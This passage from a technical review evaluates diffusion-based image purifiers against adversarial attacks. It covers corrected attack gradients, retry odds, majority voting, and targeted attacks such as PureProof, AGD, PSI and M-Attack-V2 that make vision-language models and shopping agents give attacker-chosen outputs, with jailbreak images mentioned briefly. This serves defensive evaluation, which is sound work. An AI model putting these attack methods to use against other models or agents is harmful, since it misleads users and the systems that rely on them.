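$$\Pr(\hat{x} \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $p(\hat{x})$ is the probability of $\hat{x}$ among natural images. The output should therefore be both natural and close to the input. An adversarial image isn't natural, so the purifier should almost never return one.

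Kassis and colleagues object that the score network is itself a neural network, and an attacker can exploit its errors. Their proof starts from the attacker's goal, the probability of a wrong label averaged over every random path $\tau$ that the purification might take:

$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \hat{x})\; p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau$$

Each path ends in a particular image $\hat{x}$, and the classifier's answer to that image doesn't depend on where the path started. The gradient is therefore

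$$\nabla_x Q = \int \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \hat{x})\; \nabla_x\, p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau$$

The attacker raises $Q$ by making paths that end in misclassified images more likely. $Q$ can also be written as an average over the purifier's random numbers, and EOT estimates the gradient of that average. Kassis and colleagues conclude that an ordinary attack with accurate gradients makes the purifier produce adversarial images, so special losses like DiffAttack's are unnecessary.

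The theorem describes this as changing the network's parameters, but the trained weights stay fixed and only the network's inputs and outputs change. The case against diffusion purifiers depends on the experiments rather than on this argument, which applies to any random step in front of a classifier, even one that only adds noise. The argument also doesn't show how far an attacker can shift the output within a given budget, or prove that the denoiser is the weak part, because the EOT gradient passes through the classifier too.

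### Errors in earlier gradients

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the repeated steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found several errors that caused mismatches in published attacks, and corrected them in a program called DiffGrad. They measured the size of most of these errors on a single CIFAR-10 image, so the exact values may not be typical.

A rounding difference in the time $t$ was enough to ruin the gradient. A widely used software library stores $t$ in one number format, but checkpointing code may use another when it repeats a step. The network then receives slightly different times in the two passes, and the differences add up. At a noise level of 0.1, the error was as large as the gradient.

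The gradient error was larger for guided purifiers such as GDMP. A pixel change affects their output through both the noised image and the guidance, but earlier attacks ignored the effect through the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, as with CLIPure. Standard software doesn't track these by default. For GDMP at a noise level of 0.036, the error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.

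Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code implemented the surrogate process incorrectly. It ran the purifier forward in short steps but computed gradients for longer steps, using images from the short-step run. With DiffHammer's settings, the resulting error was also about as large as the gradient.

DiffGrad also records all the random noise so that it can reuse the same noise exactly, which matters when guidance depends on it. It purifies many copies of an image in parallel, so the attacker can average the gradient over up to 128 runs for CIFAR-10. Earlier software usually purified one copy at a time, and most researchers used only 10 to 20 runs. Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64 runs.

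Kassis and colleagues probably overstate one improvement. They compare their 48.1% for DiffPure with 62.1% from Liu and colleagues, but that figure matches Liu and colleagues' result for a version with a retrained diffusion model. For ordinary DiffPure, Liu and colleagues report 56.0%, and 48.9% under a longer attack. A stricter test gives better evidence that the corrections matter. When all 20 purifications of the finished image had to give the correct label, Kassis and colleagues measured 30.9%, compared with 56.3% in the earlier evaluation they repeated.

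### Trying the same image again

An attacker who fails once can often submit the same image again, and the purifier will draw new noise. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attacker with a 10% chance of success per try has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If the chance per try is only 1%, the attacker still has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and a 63% chance in 100. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this effect of repeated tries the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

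An average over many images doesn't show this risk. If a purifier has a robust accuracy of 90% when each image gets one try, the share of images that survive 20 tries is still 90% if the same 10% always fail, but falls to 12% if every image has a 10% chance of failing on each try. A tester has to purify each image many times to tell these cases apart.

A login system might block someone after ten failures, but a spam filter usually lets the sender try as often as they like. If the purifier uses the same noise for every request, retrying an identical image doesn't help the attacker. However, an attacker who learns that noise can compute an attack for the exact purifier in use.

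Kassis and colleagues tested three attacks with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images. Under "any failure", an image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier is right on all ten purified copies at every attack step. Under "majority", the most common label among the ten must be right. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the figures from DiffHammer's original code for comparison.

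| Purifier and attack | Any failure, DiffHammer's code | Any failure, corrected | Majority, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, standard | 36.9 | 17.2 | 39.5 |
| DiffPure, DiffAttack | 33.8 | 15.6 | 39.5 |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 22.7 | 10.2 | 38.3 |
| GDMP, standard | 31.1 | 7.0 | 16.8 |
| GDMP, DiffAttack | 37.7 | 3.9 | 14.5 |
| GDMP, DiffHammer | 27.5 | 7.8 | 25.4 |

Correct gradients lowered accuracy in every row. With them, the specialized attacks also lost most of their advantage when the defense used a majority vote, and against GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the standard attack. On ImageNet with a DeiT-S, majority-vote accuracy was 42.2% under DiffAttack and 32.8% under the standard attack.

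When one failure was enough for an attack to count as successful, DiffHammer still beat the standard attack on DiffPure by 7 points, or 18 of 256 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but a gap this large would be fairly unusual by chance alone. Concentrating on vulnerable runs may help in the situation DiffHammer was designed for.

The any-failure figures probably overstate the risk from an attacker who gets only a few tries. The attacks ran for up to 100 steps, so an image could undergo 1,000 purifications, and a single error counted as a failure. If the purifier spoiled a clean image 0.5% of the time, that image would have a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 purifications. An attacker who finds such a failure on their own computer can't make the real system use the same random noise. Running the same number of purifications on clean images would show how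 many of the failures the attack caused.

### Deciding by majority vote

Kassis and colleagues propose majority voting as a better way to use a random purifier. The defender purifies $K$ copies of the image, classifies each, and returns the most common label. With two possible labels, if each copy is classified correctly 60% of the time, a vote over 11 copies is correct 75% of the time. If the attack lowers the accuracy on each copy to 40%, the vote is correct only 25% of the time. Voting therefore protects images when the attack has lowered the accuracy on each copy but not below 50%, and it makes retrying less useful.

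Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the number of copies, even though the attacker facing 128 copies also had better gradients:

| Copies | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 39.5 | 16.8 |
| 128 | 47.7 | 32.8 |

Purifying ten copies of one of these tiny pictures takes little more time than purifying one, because a GPU can process the copies together. Purification took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128. On ImageNet, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25. With a vote over eight copies, DiffPure and GDMP kept 30% to 33% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75% to 77% on clean images.

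A VLM writes free text, so two correct answers may share few words. The defender therefore needs another readout, a rule for combining several answers into one.

### Low-frequency perturbations

Random noise hides coarse changes less well than the fine patterns that ordinary PGD tends to produce. To create coarse changes, Kassis and colleagues adapted UnMarker, an attack that removes hidden watermarks from images. It passes the image through a chain of filters $K$, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, while here the attacker learns separate weights for every pixel. The attacker also learns a direct change $\delta$, which the filters smooth out. The attack minimizes

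$$\ell\big(F(P(K(x+\delta))), y\big) + c\,\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, K(x+\delta)) - 0.05,\; 0\}$$

where $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves away from the correct label and $c$ is a large constant. The second term is zero as long as LPIPS, the measure of visible difference, stays within 0.05. Beyond that it grows quickly. The attack discards any result over the limit.

This attack defeated both purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, even with majority voting. On ImageNet, accuracy was at most 0.4%, or one image in 256, for both purifiers with each of three classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with a vote over 128 copies, accuracy was between 0.0% and 3.1%. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier didn't help, as accuracy was only 0.8%.

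The attack limits visible difference but sets no maximum change per pixel, so these results don't mean that accuracy is zero at a budget of 8/255 or 4/255. DiffPure with majority voting kept 30% to 48% accuracy against an attacker confined to the usual budgets. But real attackers have no reason to respect a per-pixel budget, so a defender can't rely on that accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that bends the image slightly. DiffPure had kept 55.0% accuracy against this kind of attack in its original tests. With corrected gradients, the attack also defeated the purifiers, but the distortion was obvious on ImageNet pictures.

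### Does the protection come from randomness or denoising?

Researchers disagree about which part of the purifier provides its robustness. Lucas and colleagues built a version of DiffPure that used the same initial noise for every image. It kept 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one of AutoAttack's attacks, compared with 88% for the random version. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the random version. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from denoising and that defenders should avoid randomness where they can.

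But later attacks reduced accuracy far below 88%, so this attack was weak and we can learn little from the comparison about stronger ones. Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only source of randomness, although its reverse steps add fresh noise too. If they fixed only the initial noise, their "deterministic" purifier was still partly random.

Liu and colleagues tested the purifier's forward and reverse noise separately by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. A purifier with both kinds of noise kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the forward noise, but lost most of it when the attacker also knew the reverse noise. A version with deterministic reverse steps lost almost all of its robustness when the attacker knew the forward noise. They concluded that randomness mainly keeps the attacker from finding the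 most damaging direction, and that the denoiser is weak at removing perturbations.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, reached a similar conclusion and measured both parts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the attacker did not know the noise and 23.7% when the noise was fixed and known. By this measure, about two thirds of the apparent robustness came from randomness. On ImageNet, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%.

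EOT recovered only part of the difference, lowering the CIFAR-10 figure from 71.9% to 59.3%. Liu and Wei explain that EOT finds a perturbation that works fairly well on average over many runs, while the test uses one particular run. The EOT perturbation and the best one for that run had a cosine similarity of only 0.17, compared with 0.08 for perturbations computed on two different runs.

They trace the remaining robustness to compression. With the noise $\xi$ fixed, two slightly different images come out of the purifier closer together than they went in. The compression rate measures how much of a small change $\eta$ to a clean image $x_0$ is left:

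$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert P(x_0+\eta;\xi) - P(x_0;\xi)\rVert}{\lVert \eta \rVert}$$

A lower rate means that the purifier shrinks the perturbation more. More noise strengthened this effect on CIFAR-10:

| Noise level | Compression rate | Accuracy with known noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 23.7 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 35.3 |

Denoising therefore provides some protection, but very little at low noise levels. This matters for VLMs because their defenders often keep the noise at 0.05 or below to preserve detail. The values may differ for larger images.

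The evidence favors Liu and colleagues' view that randomness accounts for most of the measured robustness, since Lucas and colleagues used a much weaker attack. Unknown noise still hinders an attacker who gets only one try, and a defender can keep random numbers secret more easily than a purifier's design. But the advice to avoid randomness also makes sense, because a random defense gives an attacker a new chance with every retry and makes its weaknesses hard to measure.

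### Attempts to strengthen the purifier

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the suspect image only as guidance, which should keep the perturbation out of the starting point. Its developers reported accuracies above 92% on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks. But all of the attacker's influence passes through the guidance, which earlier gradient calculations left out. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured accuracies of 26% to 28% with a majority vote over 128 copies, and 3% to 4% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure. Both majority-vote accuracies are lower than those for DiffPure and GDMP with the same number of copies.

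Liu and colleagues instead try to improve the denoiser with Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT). They compute perturbations that make a classifier fail after one-step denoising, then train the diffusion model to remove them. Because the model is designed to remove normally distributed noise, they first replace each value in the perturbation with the value of the same rank in a random sample from a normal distribution. This keeps the perturbation's pattern but makes it look more like ordinary noise.

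They tested the retrained purifiers themselves, using PGD with EOT. The shorter attack used 20 steps and averaged over 10 runs, and the longer one used 200 steps and averaged over 20 runs. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Images and attack | Original | With ADDT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shorter | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10, longer | 48.9 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, shorter | 46.9 | 48.0 |
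| ImageNet, longer | 35.3 | 35.8 |

ADDT added 6 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 but about 1 point or less on ImageNet, whose images are closer to what a VLM receives. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger images may need a bigger model and more training data. ADDT also raised accuracy when the attacker knew the noise, so at least some of the gain came from better denoising.

A defender can also add randomness to the reverse process. When Liu and colleagues inserted extra random corrections, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell slightly. More randomness makes EOT less precise, so the attacker needs more runs, but it doesn't help the denoiser remove a perturbation.

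ADBM, a purifier based on a "bridge" diffusion model, is another attempt to improve on DiffPure. According to Liu and Wei, ADBM's developers also retested the original DiffPure and found 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to Lee and Kim's 46.8%. The lower estimate is more credible for a single purification at the usual budget because two separate groups got similar results.

### A checklist for a credible test

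1. **Specify what the attacker knows.** List the model, the purifier and its noise level separately. Run one test in which the attacker also knows the random numbers, to measure the denoiser on its own.

2. **Use exact gradients.** Compute them by checkpointing, and confirm that every repeated step reproduces the stored image. For a guided purifier, include the route through the guidance and turn on second derivatives. If exact gradients are impossible, use a surrogate process.

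3. **Average over enough runs.** Ten per attack step is a practical minimum for CIFAR-10, and 64 is better for a final result. Keep increasing both the runs and the steps until accuracy stops falling.

4. **Look for signs of broken gradients.** A gradient-free attack shouldn't beat one that uses gradients. Accuracy should also approach zero when the attacker may change the pixels without limit.

5. **Purify the finished image many times.** Report the failure rate for each image, the chance of at least one failure in a stated number of tries, and the accuracy of a majority vote if the real system will use one. Run the same number of purifications on clean images.

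6. **Include coarse perturbations.** Test a low-frequency attack with a limit on visible difference, alongside PGD with a limit per pixel.

7. **Plan for the cost.** Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight GPUs to run their longer attack on 1,024 ImageNet pictures, or roughly 80 GPU-minutes per picture. A smaller sample is cheaper but less precise. With 256 pictures and an accuracy near 40%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

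## Attacks on vision-language models that survive purification

Attacking a purified VLM takes more compute than attacking a purified classifier, because every step of the search also runs a language model with billions of parameters. Researchers have therefore run smaller tests, or replaced the VLM and the purifier with substitutes that need less compute.

### DiffCAP's adaptive test

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against an attacker who knew about it, using 100 images from each of four benchmarks and a budget of 8/255. They made DiffCAP the first layer of the VLM, so at each of 50 steps the attacker saw how the model responded to a freshly purified image. They estimated the gradient with BPDA, treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. A second version also averaged the gradient over three random runs. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions and percentages for questions.

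| Model and benchmark | Clean | Clean, purified | BPDA, purified | BPDA with averaging, purified | BPDA, not purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 90.1 | 92.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 27.1 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 63.9 | 62.7 | 50.6 | 56.5 | 19.1 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 24.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.1 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 125.9 | 122.2 | 115.9 | 114.9 | 21.9 |
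| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 81.7 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 20.9 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 36.9 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 8.8 |

The largest reported losses are 13.3 points for OpenFlamingo on Flickr30k and 15.2 points for LLaVA on TextVQA. Both are measured against scores on clean images without a purifier, so they include any loss caused by DiffCAP itself. The attack accounts for 12.1 of the 13.3 points on Flickr30k, but only 3.4 of the 15.2 points on TextVQA, where DiffCAP accounts for the other 11.8. The TextVQA test had only 100 questions, so the 3.4 points could be due to chance.

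The test meets some requirements of a strong evaluation, since the attacker knew the model, the purifier and its settings, and ran the real purifier at every step. But it used a crude substitute for the gradient, one that had made DiffPure look far more robust than it was on CIFAR-10. It also averaged over only three runs, which leaves 58% of the random error of a single run. In four of the eight rows, the attack with averaging did less damage than the one without. The test did not include coarse perturbations or repeated purifications of the finished image.

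The last column suggests that the attack didn't find changes that survive DiffCAP. Although the attacker optimized the images against the purified model, on COCO they lowered LLaVA's score only to 115.9 with the purifier, compared with 21.9 without it. By contrast, when attackers optimized images through JPEG compression against ImageBind, the attacks succeeded more often with compression than without it.

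Fu and colleagues write that their setup lets the attacker fully exploit the stopping rule. The attacker sees the rule's result, but the substitute gradient contains no information about the rule, so the attacker can't use it to work out which pixel changes would make the embeddings settle early and DiffCAP stop too soon. At this budget, the hand-set minimum noise level of 0.04 would have limited such an attack anyway. DiffCAP has no minimum at budgets of 4/255 and below, and this test doesn't cover those budgets.

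A better attack could only lower the purified scores, so they are an upper bound on DiffCAP's robustness at this budget.

### Scoring a forced description

The attacker in that test wanted any wrong answer. In a separate test on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, Fu and colleagues used AttackVLM to try to make the model give a chosen description. AttackVLM changes the image so that its CLIP vector moves toward that of a picture matching the description. A stronger version also queries the VLM and uses its answers to adjust the image. Neither version accounted for DiffCAP.

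Researchers usually score these attacks by using CLIP to measure how similar the model's answer is to the target text. Even unrelated texts score above zero, and MiniGPT-4's answers for clean images had an average similarity of 0.42 to randomly chosen targets. AttackVLM raised the average to 0.73, and its query-based version raised it to 0.76. DiffCAP lowered these scores to 0.47 and 0.44, removing about 85% and 95% of the increases.

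### PureProof

*PureProof* (2026) presents an attack that makes a VLM give a description the attacker chose, even after the image is purified. The attacker has no access to the VLM or the purifier, and uses public models as stand-ins for both.

The attack's main idea is to avoid differentiating through the whole denoising chain. The attacker adds noise to the image and has a diffusion model estimate the clean picture in a single step, which gives a rough preview of what a purifier might return. The attacker then adjusts the original image to make this preview more similar to a picture of the target.

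The preview changes with the noise, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. To steady the gradient, PureProof adds fresh noise to the preview several times and averages the results. The *PureProof* supplement explains the effect with an approximation in which averaging over noise penalizes a sharply curved loss. Wang and colleagues used the same approximation to justify training a VLM on noisy images to make it less sensitive to noise. PureProof instead changes the image so that its resemblance to the target barely changes when noise shifts it.

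The approximation is accurate only for small noise. At a noise level of 0.15, the fresh noise has a standard deviation of about 0.46 on pixel values from −1 to 1, so the approximation is a rough guide at best. A measurement on 20 images gives more direct evidence. With the added noise, successive gradients pointed in more similar directions, and this similarity increased as the attack went on.

The developers tested PureProof against DiffPure at 0.15, GDMP and likelihood maximization. For comparison, they adapted DiffGrad, which computes accurate gradients through a purifier, to use stand-in models and a target image. The table shows how similar the VLM's answer was to the target text.

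| Model and attack | DiffPure | GDMP | Likelihood maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, adapted DiffGrad | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.492 |
| LLaVA-1.5, PureProof | 0.598 | 0.554 | 0.623 |
| MiniGPT-4, adapted DiffGrad | 0.468 | 0.459 | 0.463 |
| MiniGPT-4, PureProof | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-VL, adapted DiffGrad | 0.363 | 0.360 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3-VL, PureProof | 0.449 | 0.414 | 0.461 |

This comparison has no score for unattacked images, but the results from Fu and colleagues for MiniGPT-4 give a rough baseline. They measured 0.42 for clean images and 0.73 for a successful attack without a purifier, although they used different pictures and targets. By that standard, the adapted DiffGrad attack almost completely failed, and PureProof kept roughly 30% to 50% of the effect an attack has without a purifier.

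DiffGrad was built for attackers who have the real model and purifier, but the adapted version that PureProof outperformed was run without either. The comparison therefore doesn't show that accurate gradients are useless. An attacker with full access to a VLM and its purifier might do better than both methods.

The PureProof attack was most effective against likelihood maximization on all three models, a purifier that had also done poorly at defending ImageNet classifiers. GDMP resisted the attack best, perhaps because its settings amount to a noise level of 0.18, slightly above DiffPure's. DiffCAP, which was not tested, usually stops at much lower noise levels.

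The test setup may have given the attack some help. The developers chose some of its settings by trying them against DiffPure. A third-party summary of *PureProof* also says the attacker's stand-in was the same diffusion model that the supplement names for DiffPure and GDMP. That overlap can't explain the whole result, because likelihood maximization used a different diffusion model and PureProof scored higher against that defense.

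The supplement shows examples on GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. In one, it describes a clean photograph as a green chameleon on a leaf, but describes the attacked version as a bathroom sink area, even after DiffPure purifies it.

The third-party summary also gives success rates on images purified with DiffPure, judged by GPT-4. PureProof made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 each fully produce the target description in 11% of cases, and at least partly misled them in 77% and 73% of cases, respectively. Attacks that ignored purification never fully succeeded. An adapted version of DiffHammer also never fully succeeded on these two models, but partly misled them in 29% and 37% of cases. DiffPure at 0.15 can itself distort a picture, so the partial rates need to be compared with results on purified clean images.

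An 11% success rate is more serious for an image that many people see. If the purifier draws new noise for each viewer and every image has an 11% chance of full success each time, the attacker has a 69% chance of at least one full success across ten viewers.

PureProof is also faster than an adapted version of DiffAttack that passes through the whole chain. According to the summary, one step takes 1.8 seconds with PureProof and 44.7 seconds with the adapted DiffAttack.

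### Perturbations that resemble picture content

A diffusion purifier moves images toward natural pictures, so it is less likely to remove a perturbation that looks like part of a picture. Some attackers therefore use a diffusion model to create the adversarial image.

In *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) add noise to a clean photograph and let a diffusion model restore it, steering the model's noise estimate toward a target picture in the last few steps. They tested this method, AGD, on open models behind several defenses, including random resizing and padding, which changes the image's size and adds a border. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with AttackVLM for comparison.

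| Defense | AGD, BLIP-2 | AGD, LLaVA-1.5 | AGD, MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, LLaVA-1.5 | AttackVLM, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 41.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 34.1 | 76.1 |
| JPEG | 87.6 | 36.1 | 82.4 | 25.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| DiffPure | 82.3 | 31.4 | 80.8 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 25.6 |
| Resizing and padding | 60.8 | 21.6 | 57.2 | 26.5 | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| MimicDiffusion | 51.2 | 21.0 | 50.8 | 24.8 | 16.2 | 28.2 |

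Almost every defense lowers AttackVLM's success rate to about 25% on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 and about 16% on LLaVA. These rates are probably close to what the scoring would give without any attack. Relative to that baseline, DiffPure removed only about 11% of AGD's effect on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and about 40% on LLaVA.

Resizing and padding stopped AGD more often than DiffPure did on every model, although they need no neural network and take almost no time. MimicDiffusion did best on these three models, which is consistent with its starting from pure noise. But these tests don't measure how much either defense lowers accuracy on clean images.

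AGD's images were slightly closer to the originals than AttackVLM's, with a PSNR of about 27 compared with about 26, so larger changes to the image don't explain why AGD survives. Xia and colleagues attribute its survival to frequency. Random noise contains coarse and fine patterns in equal measure, so they expect a signal hidden in the noise to contain both too, and a filter that removes only fine patterns would then miss part of it. However, the signal they add comes from a gradient and isn't random, so it won't necessarily be spread evenly between coarse and fine patterns. Still, the explanation fits what is known about DiffPure, whose noise hides coarse patterns less well than fine ones.

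AdvDiffVLM, an earlier attack of this kind from *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024), survives simple filters too. Reducing its images to 4 bits per color lowered the similarity between LLaVA's answers and the target by only 0.004, compared with 0.012 and 0.013 for two attacks that perturb pixels directly. In tests by Xia and colleagues, DiffPure lowered AdvDiffVLM's success rate from 66.2% to 45.8% on BLIP-2 and from 36.4% to 30.4% on LLaVA.

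*Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) introduces Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), which gradually nudges the image toward the target throughout denoising, while the diffusion model keeps the result looking natural. When they attacked a photograph of shoes to make it read as a giraffe, the change consisted of faint giraffe-like patterns on the surface of the shoes.

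They tested PSI on GPT-5 against FOA, an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 16/255. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o scored the similarity between GPT-5's descriptions of the attacked image and the target picture at 0.3 or more out of 1. GPT-5 sometimes remarks that an image looks overlaid or tampered with, so they also counted successes without such a warning. The table gives both rates in percent.

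| Defense | PSI | PSI, no warning | FOA | FOA, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 62.8 | 75.8 | 56.5 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 61.1 | 56.6 | 58.7 | 48.2 |
| JPEG | 64.9 | 56.7 | 61.9 | 48.9 |
| DiffPure | 34.2 | 29.6 | 19.7 | 14.7 |

PSI clearly lost less than FOA only under DiffPure, where PSI kept 44% of its success rate and FOA kept 26%. JPEG lowered both success rates by about 14 points. Smoothing lowered both by about 17 points, and PSI's by slightly more. Yao and colleagues conclude more broadly that PSI loses less than FOA under these defenses.

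PSI and FOA differ in more than naturalness, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Yao and colleagues built a version of PSI that perturbs pixels directly, without the diffusion model. At 16/255, it succeeded on GPT-5 in 75.5% of cases, almost as often as the full method. Testing this version against DiffPure would show how much a natural appearance helps an attack survive.

The success threshold is lenient, since the judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related theme but not highly similar". This may explain why FOA succeeded in 19.7% of cases after DiffPure purification here, while the summary of PureProof reports no full successes for FOA.

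Cleaning the image can also hide signs of an attack. Without a defense, GPT-5 gave a warning in about 20% of PSI's successful attacks. The share fell to about 13% with DiffPure and about 7% with smoothing.

This suggests checking images for attacks before purifying them. When Yao and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether an image had been manipulated, it flagged 82% of PSI's images and none of the clean ones, citing oddities such as mismatched perspective and distorted shapes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged none of PSI's images, although PSI succeeded against it only 21.8% of the time, so a model that resists an attack isn't necessarily good at detecting it.

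### M-Attack and its successor

FOA builds on M-Attack, which Li and colleagues used to fool GPT-4o with random crops and public CLIP models. Yao and colleagues measured similar success rates for the two attacks on GPT-5 without a defense (73.8% for M-Attack and 75.8% for FOA). DiffPure cut FOA's success rate to 19.7%, which is a reasonable guide to how M-Attack would fare against it.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) found that successive crops gave M-Attack almost unrelated gradients, even when the crops largely overlapped. The newer version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops at each step and uses extra pictures similar to the target. Without an added purifier, these changes raised the success rate from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 40% to about 60% on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra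 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Newer models are not necessarily harder to fool. In tests by Yao and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded 12.4% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was higher, though differences in scoring may account for part of the gap.

M-Attack-V2 averages over crops, which favors perturbations that work at many positions and sizes. Resizing and padding worked fairly well against AGD, but would therefore probably be less effective against M-Attack-V2. The crops don't expose the perturbation to noise, so they give it no obvious advantage against DiffPure. An attacker could combine the crops with PureProof's previews, which do expose it to noise.

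### Jailbreaks are a separate case

PureProof, AGD, PSI and M-Attack all make the model describe an image the way the attacker chose. They need only a target picture and a public image encoder, and don't have to run the language model. The jailbreak by Qi and colleagues has no target picture and searches for an image that makes a set of harmful sentences likely, so its gradient has to pass through the language model. PureProof's shortcut would reduce the computation needed to attack the purifier, but the jailbreak's gradient would still have to pass through the language model.

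Jailbreak images also transfer less reliably between models than images that force a particular description. This helps defenders of closed models, because the attacker has to compute the image on a different model.

A jailbreaker's task is easier in other ways. The image doesn't have to look innocent, so the attacker can make large, coarse changes. Any harmful answer counts as a success. A jailbreaker who is also the user sees each answer and can try again.

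Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure, and Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP, on jailbreak images that the attacker had computed without the purifier. Their results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defense. DiffCAP's adaptive test covered only captions and answers to ordinary questions. PureProof's success shows that a perturbation can still convey a chosen meaning after DiffPure, but whether a jailbreak can also survive DiffPure has to be tested separately, with the harmful-text objective and gradients that include the purifier.

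## Comparing purifiers on screenshots and text-heavy images

An AI agent that shops or browses for a user often works from screenshots, which contain many small pictures and a lot of text. Diffusion purifiers come from research on image classifiers, which usually uses small photographs filled by a single object. Seip and Hein, whose attack on shopping agents was largely stopped by JPEG compression, wrote in 2026 that nobody had tested diffusion purifiers on screenshots, and they expected the purifiers to be too slow for agents. Lin and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers on screenshots later that year.

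### Two tasks for one agent

Their agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the reading task, it answers TextVQA questions about photographs of things like billboards and road signs. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which includes ten people's answers to each question. An answer that only a few of them gave earns partial credit.

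In the shopping task, the agent sees a 960×540-pixel page with five product cards and a search box that names a product. Each card has a 176×176-pixel photo above a product number, a price and a rating, and the agent picks one number. The choice depends on the photo of the requested product. When the researchers blanked that photo, accuracy fell to 21%, about what random guessing would give. Blanking another product's photo left accuracy at 93.5%.

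The main tests assume a grey-box attacker. On TextVQA, the attacker may change the whole photograph by up to 8/255. In the shop, the attacker controls only the photo of one wrong product, but may change it by up to 64/255. A person would notice a change that large, but two people who labeled 200 perturbed photos recognized the products at least as accurately as in clean ones.

A seller's photo also goes through the shop's own image processing, which the researchers imitated by halving the photo's size, compressing it with JPEG at quality 75 and enlarging it again. They prepared eight perturbations for each page. Five used coarse patterns, and three were "web-hardened", meaning optimized through random JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur. Without a purifier, the coarse perturbations made the agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages before the shop's processing but on only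 2 afterwards. The hardened ones worked on 37 pages before and 31 afterwards. The researchers scored each defense on each page by its result against the perturbation that hurt it most.

### The Divide-and-Conquer purifier

The study's main purifier comes from Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*. Their method, DC, adds more noise to the regions that matter most to the classifier:

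1. Run the classifier on the suspect image and build a mask $\mathcal{M}$ that covers the regions with the strongest activations.
2. Noise the masked regions to a high level $t_l$ and the rest to a lower level $t_s$.
3. Denoise the masked regions from $t_l$ down to $t_s$. At each step, fill the rest of the picture with the suspect image, noised to the current level, so that the network can match the masked regions to their surroundings.
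4. From $t_s$ down to 0, denoise the whole image as DiffPure does.

The noisy image after step 2 is

$$x(t_l,t_s) = \mathcal{M}\odot x(t_l) + (1-\mathcal{M})\odot x(t_s)$$

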